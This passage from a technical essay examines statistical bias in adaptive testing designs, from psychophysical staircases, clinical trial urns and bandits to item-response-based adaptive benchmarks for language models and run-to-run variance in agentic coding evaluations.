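| S, F, S, F | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0.1225 | 2 | 0 |
| S, F, F, either | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.1750 | 1 | 0 |
| F, S, S, S | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0525 | 1 | 1 |
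| F, S, S, F | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 0.1225 | 1 | 0 |

These tracks have a total probability of 0.675. Weighted by their probabilities, the observed rates at level 4 average 0.269, while the true rate is 0.3. The number of trials at level 4 averages 1.459, and its covariance with the observed rate is 0.0454. The formula gives a bias of −0.0454/1.459, or −0.031, which is exactly the difference between the average observed rate and the true rate.

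The same calculation for the other levels shows how the bias changes along the curve.

| Level | True success rate | Average observed rate | Share of tracks that reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.945 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.731 | 67.5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.269 | 67.5% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 15% |

Between levels 2 and 4, the average observed rate falls by 0.46 instead of 0.40, so the curve looks 16% too steep. The bias shrinks as tracks get longer. After 100 trials, the average observed rate at level 4 is only about 0.006 too low.

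The bias comes from averaging rates, and it largely disappears if the evaluator totals the successes and trials across tests before dividing. In a four-trial test, the model averages 0.2955 successes in 0.985 trials at level 4, a ratio of exactly 0.3. If she repeats the test a thousand times, dividing all the successes by all the trials gives almost the right answer, while averaging the separate rates still gives about 0.269. Kristensen and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes fit a curve to each subject separately and average the estimates, which preserves the bias. Pooling the counts avoids this but assumes every subject has the same success curve.

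The example also shows why standard formulas for the uncertainty of a success rate are only approximate here. They assume that, given the number of trials at a level, each trial succeeds independently at the true rate. Flournoy and Oron (2018), in *Statistical Implications of Informative Dose Allocation in Binary Regression*, reject this assumption for adaptive designs. In the example, the model succeeds in 18% of level 4 trials among tracks with one such trial and 37% among tracks with two, whereas the standard assumption predicts 30% for both groups.

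### Clinical trials and bandits

In clinical trials and similar designs, the bias often has the same sign for every option. Bowden and Trippa illustrate this with a rule based on drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each of two treatments. For each patient, the researchers draw a ball, give the corresponding treatment and put the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if it worked, or for the other treatment if it failed.

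A treatment that succeeds early therefore gets more patients, whose results bring its observed success rate back towards the true rate, while one that fails early gets fewer patients, so its early failures have more effect on its observed rate. In Bowden and Trippa's simulations of trials with 25 patients, the observed success rates of both treatments were too low on average, and the error was larger for the less effective treatment, though they considered the bias small.

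When researchers compare the two treatments, some of the error cancels out because both rates are too low. On a staircase, the errors add up instead, because the rates at easy levels are too high, those at hard levels are too low, and the slope depends on the difference between them.

Stopping rules can cause the same bias. Bowden and Trippa discuss a trial that treats 13 patients and continues to 34 only if at least four of the first 13 respond. With a true response rate of 30%, the average observed rate is about 27%, because trials that stop early have no later patients to offset their poor results.

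Computer scientists study a related problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that the average observed payoff of every option is biased downward or unbiased if the algorithm meets two conditions. First, if the algorithm would choose an option, it must still choose that option if the option's record were better and everything else were the same. Second, the results of an option it does not choose must not affect which of the others it picks. Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions.

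In their simplest example, an algorithm tries two options once each and gives the third trial to the one with the better result. It chooses the first option in a tie. If the options succeed with probabilities u and v, the biases are

first option: −u(1 − u) · v/2

second option: −v(1 − v) · (1 − u)/2

With success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the average observed rates are about 0.65 and 0.46, so the better option has the larger bias here. These formulas match Kaernbach's retest formula. The first option always gets the third trial after a success, but after a failure it does so only if the second option also failed. The difference between these two retest probabilities is therefore v, the second option's success probability.

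More trials do not always remove the bias. Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far, and found that the bias in the best option's average levelled off at a nonzero value. After a few bad results, the greedy algorithm can permanently abandon the best option. A staircase avoids this problem because it keeps returning to the levels around the threshold.

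### Why the likelihood stays the same

An adaptive design leaves the likelihood formula unchanged, yet the estimates are biased. This is possible because the bias depends on all the answers that could have occurred, while the likelihood depends only on those that did.

The probability of a whole track is a product with two factors for each trial:

(probability that the rule chooses this level, given the earlier levels and answers) × (probability of this answer at this level)

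In a staircase, the first factor is always 1 for the level that comes next. In a biased-coin design, it may be a quarter or three quarters. The factor doesn't contain the threshold or slope in either design, so it cannot affect which curve makes the answers most probable.

For example, the track S, F, S, F has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.1225. The same answers have the same probability under a fixed design that tests levels 3, 4, 3 and 4. The two probabilities are equal for every candidate curve, so fitting software returns the same result for both designs.

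The two designs differ in which other answers the model could have given. In the fixed design, the model could pass both, one or neither of the two trials at level 4, and the observed pass rate averages 0.3. A staircase tests levels 3, 4, 3 and 4 in that order only if the model fails the first trial at level 4. The observed pass rate at that level can then be only 0 or 0.5, and it averages 0.15. Tracks that follow other paths offset only part of this shortfall.

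The bias shrinks towards zero as the staircase gets longer, because the expected number of trials at each level keeps growing while the covariance does not. Bowden and Trippa note that this kind of convergence, which Melfi and Page established in 2000, requires the design to keep a chance of returning to the option in question. If a rule stops testing a level for good, no later trials can correct that level's estimate.

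The cancellation also requires the rule to use only the recorded levels and answers. If an experimenter sets an easier task because the subject looks confused, her choice contains information about the subject's ability that the likelihood ignores.

### Bayesian and frequentist users

A Bayesian evaluator combines the likelihood with her prior probabilities. The likelihood is the same for adaptive and fixed designs, so she draws the same conclusions from the same levels and answers under either design. She needs a sensible prior but no correction for the staircase.

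A frequentist evaluator judges a method by how it performs over many repetitions of the test on the same model. The design matters to her because it determines which results the repetitions can produce. In *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2022) describe bias as an inherently frequentist concept but note that researchers can still calculate it for a Bayesian estimate.

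If the Bayesian treats every success rate at level 4 as equally likely beforehand and ignores what the other levels imply about it, her estimate is (M + 1)/(N + 2). Over the four-trial tracks that reach level 4, this estimate averages 0.41, while the raw average is 0.269, much closer to the true rate of 0.3. Most of the error in her estimate would also occur in a fixed design. With two trials at level 4 in every test, her estimate would average 0.40, because the prior pulls it towards 0.5.

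As with the psi method, a Bayesian's errors cancel out across models if her prior matches the distribution of those models, but they don't cancel out when one model is tested repeatedly. Someone who wants to know how often a method will overstate a particular model's slope still has to calculate the frequentist bias, even if the method is Bayesian.

A frequentist also has to decide which repetitions to count. Robertson and colleagues distinguish unconditional bias, which averages over every way a trial could unfold, from conditional bias, which averages over only some of them. In the four-trial example, the unconditional error at level 4 is −0.03 among all tracks that reach it. The conditional error is −0.12 among tracks with one trial there and +0.07 among tracks with two. An evaluator who saw two trials at level 4 might reasonably care more about the last figure. Correcting for the unconditional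 error would raise her estimate, although in tests like hers the estimate is already too high on average.

### Differences between subjects

So far, every track has come from the same success curve. When subjects differ in ability, a staircase sends the stronger ones to harder levels, so pooling their answers creates a separate problem.

Suppose half of the subjects have a threshold one level above the middle of the scale and half have a threshold one level below it. At levels 2, 3 and 4, the stronger subjects succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the weaker ones with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If everyone starts at level 3, 70% of those who reach level 4 on the second trial are stronger subjects. The pooled success rate at level 4 is then 0.38, compared with 0.30 if everyone had been tested there. At level 2 it is 0.62, compared with 0.70. The pooled curve is therefore too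 shallow, whereas the usual slope bias makes it too steep.

The remedy is to include the differences between subjects in the fitted model. Kristensen and colleagues show that when each subject has a random ability, the rule for choosing levels still drops out of the likelihood, provided it uses only that subject's earlier levels and answers. Small-sample bias remains. The paper also derives a version of the covariance formula for two classes of subject. For each class, the formula weights each subject's trials by the probability that the subject belongs to that class.

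That version assumes these probabilities are calculated from the true success rates, which a researcher would have to estimate. It also introduces a second source of covariance, because the estimated success rate for a class changes with the probability that a subject belongs to it. The two sources may reinforce or offset each other, and Kristensen and colleagues could not establish in general whether differences between subjects make the bias larger or smaller.

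They also compared fixed and staircase designs by simulation, using 25, 50 or 100 subjects with 25, 50, 75 or 100 trials each, with and without random differences between subjects. This gave 48 scenarios, and they simulated 1,000 data sets for each. They chose levels at random in the fixed design and used a one-up one-down rule in the staircase. They fitted one logistic model to all the subjects in a data set.

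| Result for the staircase, compared with the fixed design | Identical subjects | Subjects who differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the slope | Larger | Larger, but by less |
| Typical error of the slope | Larger | Larger, and by more |
| Bias of the 50% point | Smaller | Similar |
| Typical error of the 50% point | Slightly smaller | Similar |

The slope bias of the staircase was smaller with 100 trials per subject and at least 50 subjects. These results support using a staircase to estimate the 50% point and a fixed design to estimate the slope. Because even the smallest data set contained 625 trials, the results are of little help in estimating the bias for one model with 30 attempts.

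The simulated curve was also unusual, because with the parameter values that Kristensen and colleagues list, an average subject succeeds slightly more than half the time even at the hardest of the ten levels. The 50% point therefore lies just beyond the hardest level, and the staircase keeps reaching the end of the scale. A fixed design spread over the same levels places most of its trials further from that point, which may explain some of the staircase's advantage.

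Kristensen and colleagues warn that learning and fatigue could slow the decline of the bias in real experiments, because the true success rates would change while the staircase was tracking them.

### Corrections and their cost

One way to remove the bias is to give more weight to trials that the rule was unlikely to choose. Bowden and Trippa adapted the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from survey research, which divides each success by the probability that the rule would assign that trial to that level:

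estimated success rate = (1/n) · Σ y/π

Here n is the number of trials in the test, and the sum covers the trials at the level in question. For each of these trials, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and π is the probability of choosing that level given the earlier results. The estimate is correct on average because dividing by π exactly offsets the chance that the trial is run at another level.

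This does not work on an ordinary staircase, because the earlier answers determine the next level. π is therefore always 0 or 1, and weighting cannot correct for levels that had no chance of being chosen. To use the method, the evaluator has to choose levels partly at random, giving each level where she wants an estimate some chance of being chosen on every trial.

Even then, the estimate can vary widely. In a two-trial test, for example, the first trial might always be at a level with a true success rate of 0.3, and the second might be at the same level with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. If the model fails the first trial and passes the second at that level, the estimate is (0 + 1/0.2)/2 = 2.5, a success rate of 250%.

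Bowden and Trippa tried two ways of reducing this variability. Inverse-probability weighting divides the weighted number of successes by the weighted number of trials, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but reintroduces some bias. Rao–Blackwellisation averages the Horvitz–Thompson estimate over every order of events that would have produced the same counts, weighting each order by its probability under the rule. This keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces its variance.

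For the two-trial test, the four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Average estimate (true rate 0.3) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 0.30 | 0.43 |

In such a small test, inverse-probability weighting removes hardly any of the bias. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is correct on average, but it gives odd results in individual tests, such as 0.9 after one success and one failure.

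The corrections work better with more trials. In Bowden and Trippa's simulations of the urn rule with 25 patients, inverse-probability weighting left negligible bias in four of six scenarios and had about the same typical error as the observed rate. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate was less accurate and took more computation.

The ranking changed when Bowden and Trippa simulated a brain cancer trial with 140 patients, three experimental treatments and a control. The rule almost stopped assigning patients to treatments that performed badly, so inverse-probability weighting gave enormous weights to the few who still received them and was generally less accurate than the observed rates. Rao–Blackwellisation removed the bias and had the smallest typical error of the methods compared. The best correction therefore depends on the assignment rule, and they did not test any of these methods on staircases.

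An ordinary staircase provides one unbiased estimate at each level, the answer to the first trial there. That answer is a success with the true probability because no earlier answer at the level affected whether the trial took place. In the four-trial example, the first answers at level 4 average exactly 0.3, but their typical error is 0.46, compared with 0.38 for the biased observed rate. Robertson and colleagues describe this trade-off in clinical trials, where unbiased estimates tend to be less precise and often have a larger mean squared error.

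Flournoy and Oron instead adjust the rate by adding one imaginary trial at the target rate q, so the estimate becomes (M + q)/(N + 1). According to R Documentation's *Shrinkage fix to bias in observed rates under adaptive dose-finding design*, this reduces both bias and variance. In the four-trial example, it reduces the typical error at level 4 from 0.38 to 0.22 but overcorrects the bias, raising the average estimate from 0.269 to 0.374, which is further from the true rate.

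In long tracks, the adjustment works better at level 4, where it leaves a bias in the opposite direction, about two fifths as large as the original. It is less suitable for levels far from the target. At level 5 of the example, the overcorrection remains larger than the original bias no matter how long the track is. Oron and Flournoy call the formula ad hoc and use it mainly to improve confidence intervals for the target threshold. They add that designs that refit a curve after every trial tend to be more biased than up-and-down designs, because the observed rates have more influence on where those designs place later trials.

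Whitehead's 1986 method for trials that stop early could also be applied to a staircase, and it does not require levels to be chosen at random. The evaluator looks for the true curve that would, on average, produce the estimates she obtained. For example, if her fitted slope is 1.4 and simulated tests with a true slope of 1 give 1.4 on average, she reports 1. Leek and colleagues published a similar correction that uses simulations done in advance.

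Bowden and Trippa considered this method for adaptive clinical trials but thought it unattractive, because random variation in the simulations makes it hard to tell when the search has converged. For short staircases, the evaluator can avoid that variation by working through every possible track, as Kaernbach did for tests of up to 30 trials. A single infinite slope makes the average infinite, so she also has to replace ordinary maximum likelihood with a fit that always returns a finite slope, or match medians instead of averages.

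## Adaptive choice of test items for AI models, 2025 to 2026

A staircase can bias its estimate of the slope because it uses the same answers to choose tasks and to estimate the slope. The adaptive tests that researchers built for language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid this by taking the slopes from other test-takers' answers, collected in advance, and estimating only one number for each new model. This removes part of the staircase bias but introduces other errors. The method, computerized adaptive testing, comes from education, where licensing exams for nurses and doctors use it.

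### The testing loop

The evaluator starts with a bank of test questions, or items. Many test-takers have already answered them, and she uses their answers to calibrate the bank, which means giving each item a difficulty d and a discrimination a. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker. A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, so the ability is a 50% threshold. The discrimination is a slope, but it belongs to the item instead of the model. On an item one unit easier than its ability, a model succeeds 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

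For each new model, the evaluator keeps a running estimate of the ability and sets the unused item that should tell her most about it. The information from one item is

I = a² · p(1 − p)

For a fixed discrimination, this is highest when the item's difficulty equals the ability. But the discrimination enters as a square, so a sharply discriminating item can be worth more than a well-matched one. Suppose the current estimate is 1:

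| Difficulty | Discrimination | Predicted success rate | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 0.42 |

She sets the third item, although she expects the model to fail it. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes this loop for safety benchmarks and notes the same preference for highly discriminating items.

After each answer, the evaluator updates the ability estimate and chooses the next item. She stops after a set number of items or when the standard error, 1/√(sum of the items' information), is small enough. If every item's difficulty equals the model's ability, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes 45 items with a discrimination of 1, or 12 with a discrimination of 2.

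Calibration usually doesn't involve the feedback that makes staircase slopes too steep. ATLAS, for example, calibrates only on models that answered every item in the bank. When the evaluator tests a new model, its answers determine its later items, but the evaluator uses those answers only to estimate a 50% point, which adaptive testing hardly biases.

The evaluator has still assumed a slope for the new model, as psychophysicists do when they fix the slope in advance. If the model's success rate falls more gradually with difficulty than the calibration group's did, the evaluator's predictions for much easier or harder items will be wrong.

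### Savings and accuracy

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, designed Fluid Benchmarking to track language models during training. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested saved versions of six other models using 10 to 500 items per test. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much its score jumped between consecutive saved versions.

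With 100 random items and ordinary accuracy scores, the predicted rank was off by 16.9 places on average. Scoring random items with the item response model reduced this to 10.6, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 8.7. With the same two changes, the index of jumps between versions fell from 19.8 to 17.8 and then to 6.1. The scoring therefore accounted for most of the improvement in ranking, and the adaptive choice for most of the improvement in stability. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking did better on both measures than random sampling with fifty times as many items.

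Neither measure can detect a bias that shrinks every ability estimate by the same fraction. The ranks would stay the same, and so would Hofmann and colleagues' index, because it divides the jumps by the total change over training.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* introduces ATLAS, which was calibrated on more than 3,000 models and includes a guess rate for each item. ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative items and stops when the standard error reaches a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. With a limit of 0.1, it used 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Its ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it used 48 items, and the average difference was 0.064, compared with 0.103 for random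 items.

ATLAS has a smaller advantage when the goal is to estimate the percentage of correct answers. When ATLAS converted its TruthfulQA ability estimates back into accuracy, the average error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 100 random items. ATLAS used half as many items as the random sample, a much smaller reduction than it achieved relative to the full benchmark.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a bank of 2,815 Chinese medical examination questions, calibrated on more than 40,000 students. 38 language models took both the full bank and an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of 0.3. The adaptive test needed 37 items on average and took about 8 minutes instead of nearly 7 hours. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with the full-bank estimates and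 had a typical error of 0.150.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) introduces Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a system for testing models on skills that have no large calibrated item bank, such as refusing harmful requests or resisting pressure to agree with a false claim. The system calibrates between 183 and 416 items per skill on nine reference models. A new model then attempts at most about 50 chosen items, 40 times each. If its ability falls outside the range of the reference models, the system searches for new items that the model passes about half the time.

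| System | Calibrated on | Items per test | Main measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Benchmarking | 102 models | 10 to 500, set in advance | Rank on a related benchmark |
| ATLAS | Over 3,000 models | 30 to 89 on average | Average size of the error |
| Medical test | Over 40,000 students | 37 on average | Correlation, typical error and average bias |
| Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | 9 models | Up to about 50, with 40 attempts each | Average size of the error |

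Only the medical study lists average bias among its main measures. But Wang and colleagues publish both the adaptive and full-bank estimates for five new models and four skills, so readers can work out the direction of each error. In the 13 cases inside the reference range, six adaptive estimates were too high and seven too low, and the average error was −0.03. The average size of the errors, ignoring direction, was much larger, between 0.13 and 0.24 depending on the skill. Outside the range, one model's estimate was 1.31 too high and another's was 1.35 too low.

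None of these comparisons with a full bank can detect an error in the difficulty and discrimination ratings that affects the short and long tests equally, because both tests use the same ratings. A full bank is also the wrong standard for a model that is too capable for its items. Fluid Benchmarking gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of its 102 calibration models solved, so it cannot measure how far a stronger model surpasses them. When ATLAS calibrated ARC, a science benchmark, on older models and tested newer ones, the average ability error rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at the strictest stopping limit.

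### Estimates that are too extreme

Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and attempts 40 items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. It should pass about 35, which gives a maximum likelihood estimate of ln(35/5), or 1.95. Two more passes would raise the estimate to 2.51, but two fewer would lower it only to 1.55. Because of this asymmetry, the estimate is about 0.1 too high on average. This average excludes the 0.6% of tests in which the model passes all 40 items and the estimate is infinite. For a model much weaker than the items, the maximum likelihood estimate is too low on average.

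Lord analysed this bias in 1983, and Warm published a correction in 1989. In the two-parameter model, Warm's method multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the total information and maximises the product. Firth's penalty for success curves uses the same idea. For items of equal difficulty and discrimination, Warm's method is equivalent to adding half a pass and half a failure, so 35 passes out of 40 give estimated log-odds of ln(35.5/5.5), or 1.86.

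The bias almost disappears when the items match the model's ability, because lucky and unlucky runs then have equal effects. Adaptive testing therefore partly corrects the bias, as long as the bank contains hard enough items.

The hardest item in the medical bank has a difficulty of 1.44, while the strongest models have abilities above 2. OpenAI's o1 answered 90% of its 73 adaptively chosen items correctly, about the same share as on the full bank.

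ATLAS uses Warm's correction for its full-bank estimates but not during the adaptive test, because the correction can be unstable after only a few answers. Like most of these systems, it relies on a prior at that stage.

### The pull of the prior

A prior keeps early estimates finite but pulls every estimate towards its own average. If the prior and the estimation error are both roughly bell-shaped, the size of the pull is

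(standard error / standard deviation of the prior)²

where the standard error already takes the prior into account. The medical test uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and stops at a standard error of 0.3. It should therefore pull abilities about 9% of the way towards 0, which for a model with an ability of 2.25 is an error of 0.2. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation uses a prior three times as wide, which would reduce the pull to 1% at the same standard error.

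Zheng and colleagues tested their stopping rules on 3,600 simulated test-takers, with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5. When the test stopped at a standard error of 0.5, the typical error was 0.72. Most of the excess over 0.5 comes from the prior. The formula gives a 25% pull toward the prior's mean, which combines with the random error to produce a typical error of about 0.68.

Estimates in these simulations are too low for strong test-takers and too high for weak ones. These errors cancel in the average bias, which is therefore almost useless for measuring the pull toward the middle. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the average that stopping at 0.316 gave less biased estimates than the full bank of 2,815 items. That rule should produce an error of about 0.35 for a test-taker at either end of the range.

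The average difference between adaptive and full-bank scores for the 38 real models was only −0.033, because positive and negative differences partly cancelled out. On average, the eight strongest models scored 0.17 higher on the adaptive test than on the full bank, while thirteen models in the middle of the ranking scored 0.17 lower. The prior can't explain the strongest models' higher scores, since it should have pulled them down.

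Zheng and colleagues report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which is unlikely if the reported errors are random. Five of the models had full-bank abilities between 0.97 and 0.99, and with random errors of the reported size, an adaptive test would put five such models in the right order about once in 120 attempts. Someone should check the published table independently before relying on the errors reported for individual models.

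Errors from a prior cancel out only across the whole population it describes, but evaluators of new AI models often test models at the top of the ability range. There, the prior lowers ability estimates most for the strongest models, which makes their lead over older models look smaller than it is.

### Stopping when the standard error looks small

The evaluator estimates the standard error from the estimated ability, so a lucky or unlucky run can change when the test stops.

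In another example, an evaluator tests the same model, with an ability of 2, using a bank whose items all have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. She uses maximum likelihood and stops once the standard error is 0.5 or less, which requires the information to be at least 4. With these items, the information is the number of passes times the number of failures, divided by the number of attempts. After 30 passes and 4 failures it is 3.5, so she continues. One more failure raises it to 4.3 and ends the test.

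The test therefore tends to end just after a failure, when the estimate has dropped. On average it takes about 42 items and underestimates ability by about 0.1. A fixed test of 42 items would overestimate ability by about 0.1, so the stopping rule reverses the direction of the bias. The effect is small with well-matched items, because one more pass or failure hardly changes the information.

A minimum test length limits the bias. In ATLAS, the 30-item minimum often determined the test length by itself. Tests with stopping limits of 0.2 and 0.3 averaged 30 items on both HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

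Dynamic Boundary Evaluation stops when the ability estimate has moved by less than 0.02 after each of three consecutive items. Wang and colleagues decided against stopping on the standard error because a narrow prior can make the standard error small before the model's answers give a good estimate of its ability. A steady estimate can still be wrong. Each new item has less influence than the last, so the estimate will eventually settle even if the chosen items happen to suit the model unusually well or badly.

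In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and concluded that early stopping is reliable only with a valid sequential rule. Some of the methods they reviewed give error guarantees that hold even if the evaluator checks the result after every answer. A standard error calculated as if the test length were fixed in advance does not provide this guarantee.

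### Items that look too informative

An evaluator who always picks the items with the highest estimated discrimination will tend to pick items whose discrimination has been overestimated. Suppose every item in a bank has a true discrimination of 1, but the calibrated values scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The top tenth will have an average calibrated discrimination of 1.53. If she draws items from that tenth whose difficulty matches the model's ability, she will calculate a standard error of 0.3 after 19 items, but the true standard error will be 0.46.

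The overestimated slopes also make the ability estimate move too little after each answer. If the test starts far from the true ability, the estimate stays too close to the starting point for longer.

The size of the problem depends on how many test-takers the calibration used. Wang and colleagues had only nine reference models, and many of their fitted discriminations hit the highest or lowest value allowed. When they held out a tenth of the results, the two-parameter model predicted them worse than a model with equal discriminations did, for each of the four skills. They therefore gave every item the same discrimination. Item selection then cannot favour items with exaggerated discriminations, but the model will be wrong wherever the items' discriminations really differ.

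Fluid Benchmarking is more exposed to this error because it estimates a separate discrimination for every item from 102 calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues used priors that pull extreme values towards the average, which should reduce the error. The medical bank is the least exposed, because its calibration group was large and its discriminations have a standard deviation of only 0.08.

The results for ATLAS allow a rough check of its standard error. If its errors were normally distributed with a standard error of 0.1, their average size would be 0.08. The average was close to that figure on TruthfulQA (0.064) and ARC (0.084), but nearly twice as large on HellaSwag (0.157) and WinoGrande (0.155), another test of everyday reasoning. Such a gap could come from exaggerated discriminations, from a few models reaching the limit of 500 items without the required precision, or from the use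 of different estimation methods for the short and full tests.

Preferring discriminating items also helps exclude questions with wrong answer keys, which often discriminate poorly because strong models fail them too. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled items in random tests of 100 MMLU questions, and 0.01 in adaptive ones. An evaluator could keep this advantage and still get a valid standard error by calibrating the item bank twice, on separate halves of the calibration group. One set of discriminations would be used to choose items, and the other to score the test and calculate the standard error.

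### Searching for items at the boundary

Instead of choosing from a calibrated bank, an evaluator can generate new items, let the model attempt each one a few times, and keep those it passes about half the time. Some easy items will be kept because the model happened to fail them more often than usual. Suppose the model's true success rate is 90% on nine tenths of the candidates and 50% on the rest, and the evaluator keeps every item the model passes exactly twice in four independent attempts. On average, about 54% of the kept items will be ones with a true success rate of 90%.

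| True success rate | Share of candidates | Chance of exactly two passes | Share of the items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4.9% | 54% |
| 50% | 10% | 37.5% | 46% |

The model is unlikely to fail an easy item twice in four attempts, but there are so many easy items that they make up 54% of those kept. The model's true success rate is 90% on the easy items and 50% on the others, so its true rate on all the kept items is 0.54 × 90% + 0.46 × 50%, or about 72%. Its success rate on the attempts used for selection is exactly 50%, whatever the mix of candidates.

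If she now runs new attempts on the kept items, the average success rate will be about 72%, their true average. The new attempts are unbiased because they had no influence on which items she kept. Kaernbach's double-trial method works for the same reason. The new results show her that the set is too easy, though she would still need harder items to fix it.

The error comes back if she uses the new attempts to select items again. If she keeps only the items that the model again passes twice in four attempts, their true success rate falls to 55%. That set is better, but its success rate in the second round is also exactly 50%, so she needs a third round to measure the true rate.

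Dynamic Boundary Evaluation makes lucky selection much rarer by using more attempts. The model first tries an item 14 times. If it passes between 30% and 70% of these, it tries 26 more times, and for most skills the search keeps the item if the model passes between 40% and 60% of all 40 attempts. An item with a true success rate of 90% has less than one chance in a million of being kept.

Items closer to the boundary are harder to exclude. An item with a true success rate of 70% is kept about 9% of the time, compared with 73% for an item with a true rate of 50%. If nine tenths of the candidates had a true rate of 70% and the rest 50%, the model's true success rate on the kept items would be 61%. The real mix of candidates is unknown, and the error may be smaller because the search shifts towards kinds of items that have already given results near 50%.

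Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does protect the difficulty ratings from this error. When it tests a new model, the nine reference models attempt every kept item, and the system calculates the difficulty from their answers alone, so the new model's luck during the search cannot affect the ratings.

The estimate of the new model's ability is less protected against bias. In the published algorithm, the reference models attempt the new items after the search, and the system then calculates the new model's ability from its attempts on the old and new items. The algorithm lists no new attempts by that model between the search and this calculation. If the system reuses the search attempts, the model in the 61% example would appear to pass about 54% of the kept items. An ability estimate based on those answers alone would be about 0.3 units too low, though including the answers on the original bank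 would reduce the error.

Wang and colleagues ran a related check on the nine reference models. For each model, they searched for boundary items, calculated the items' difficulty from the other eight models, and predicted how often that model should pass them. The predictions averaged between 46% and 60%, depending on the skill. The search therefore finds items near the boundary, but the check cannot show how large the selection error is. The 60% average, for refusing harmful requests, could come from lucky selection or from a statistical model of success that fits these items badly.

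They also point out that observed success rates on the kept items cluster around 50%, with about the spread expected from chance. This is weak evidence, because the search keeps only items with observed rates close to 50%.

The estimates for models outside the reference range remained uncertain even with the new items. In six such cases, Wang and colleagues estimated the model's ability twice, once from the new items plus the whole original bank and once from the new items plus only the original items the adaptive test had chosen. The two results differed by between 0.12 and 0.61, although the stated standard errors were all below 0.05. Many attempts at the same item make its success rate precise but don't average out differences between items.

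Fresh attempts would add little computation to the search. Calibrating 50 new items already takes 18,000 attempts by the nine reference models, and 40 fresh attempts per item by the new model would add 2,000.

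## Models that answer the same task differently each time

A language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. It can also pass one task and fail another with the same difficulty rating. Repeating the same tasks averages out the variation between attempts but not the variation between tasks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. Let p be the model's success probability on a particular task, and S the average of p over all the tasks at one level. For a single attempt at a randomly chosen task,

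S(1 − S) = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) within tasks

Suppose two models each succeed half the time at level 3. The first has a 50% chance on every task. The second passes the same half of the tasks every time and fails the rest. The total variance of a pass/fail result on a randomly chosen task is 0.25 for both models, but it is entirely within tasks for the first and entirely between tasks for the second.

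Prompt wording is another source of variation, which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates separately. Its method treats wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the task, answer format and scoring the same.

### How much repeated runs vary

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

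One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Its chance of solving a random task at least once in five attempts was 52.9%, and its chance of solving it all five times was 15.5%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on each attempt, those figures would be 88% and 0.5%. If every attempt at a given task had the same result, both would be 34.4%. The agent's chance of success therefore varies a lot from task to task, and its results also vary a lot between attempts at the same task.

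The spread of the scores gives a rough estimate of how much variation is within tasks and how much is between them. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with one of the agent programs, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If attempts at the 500 tasks were independent, this implies a within-task variance of 0.098, about 54% of the total variance of 0.182. The other 46% is between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the between-task share, called the intraclass correlation, because the stability of agents' results varied with task complexity and model capability.

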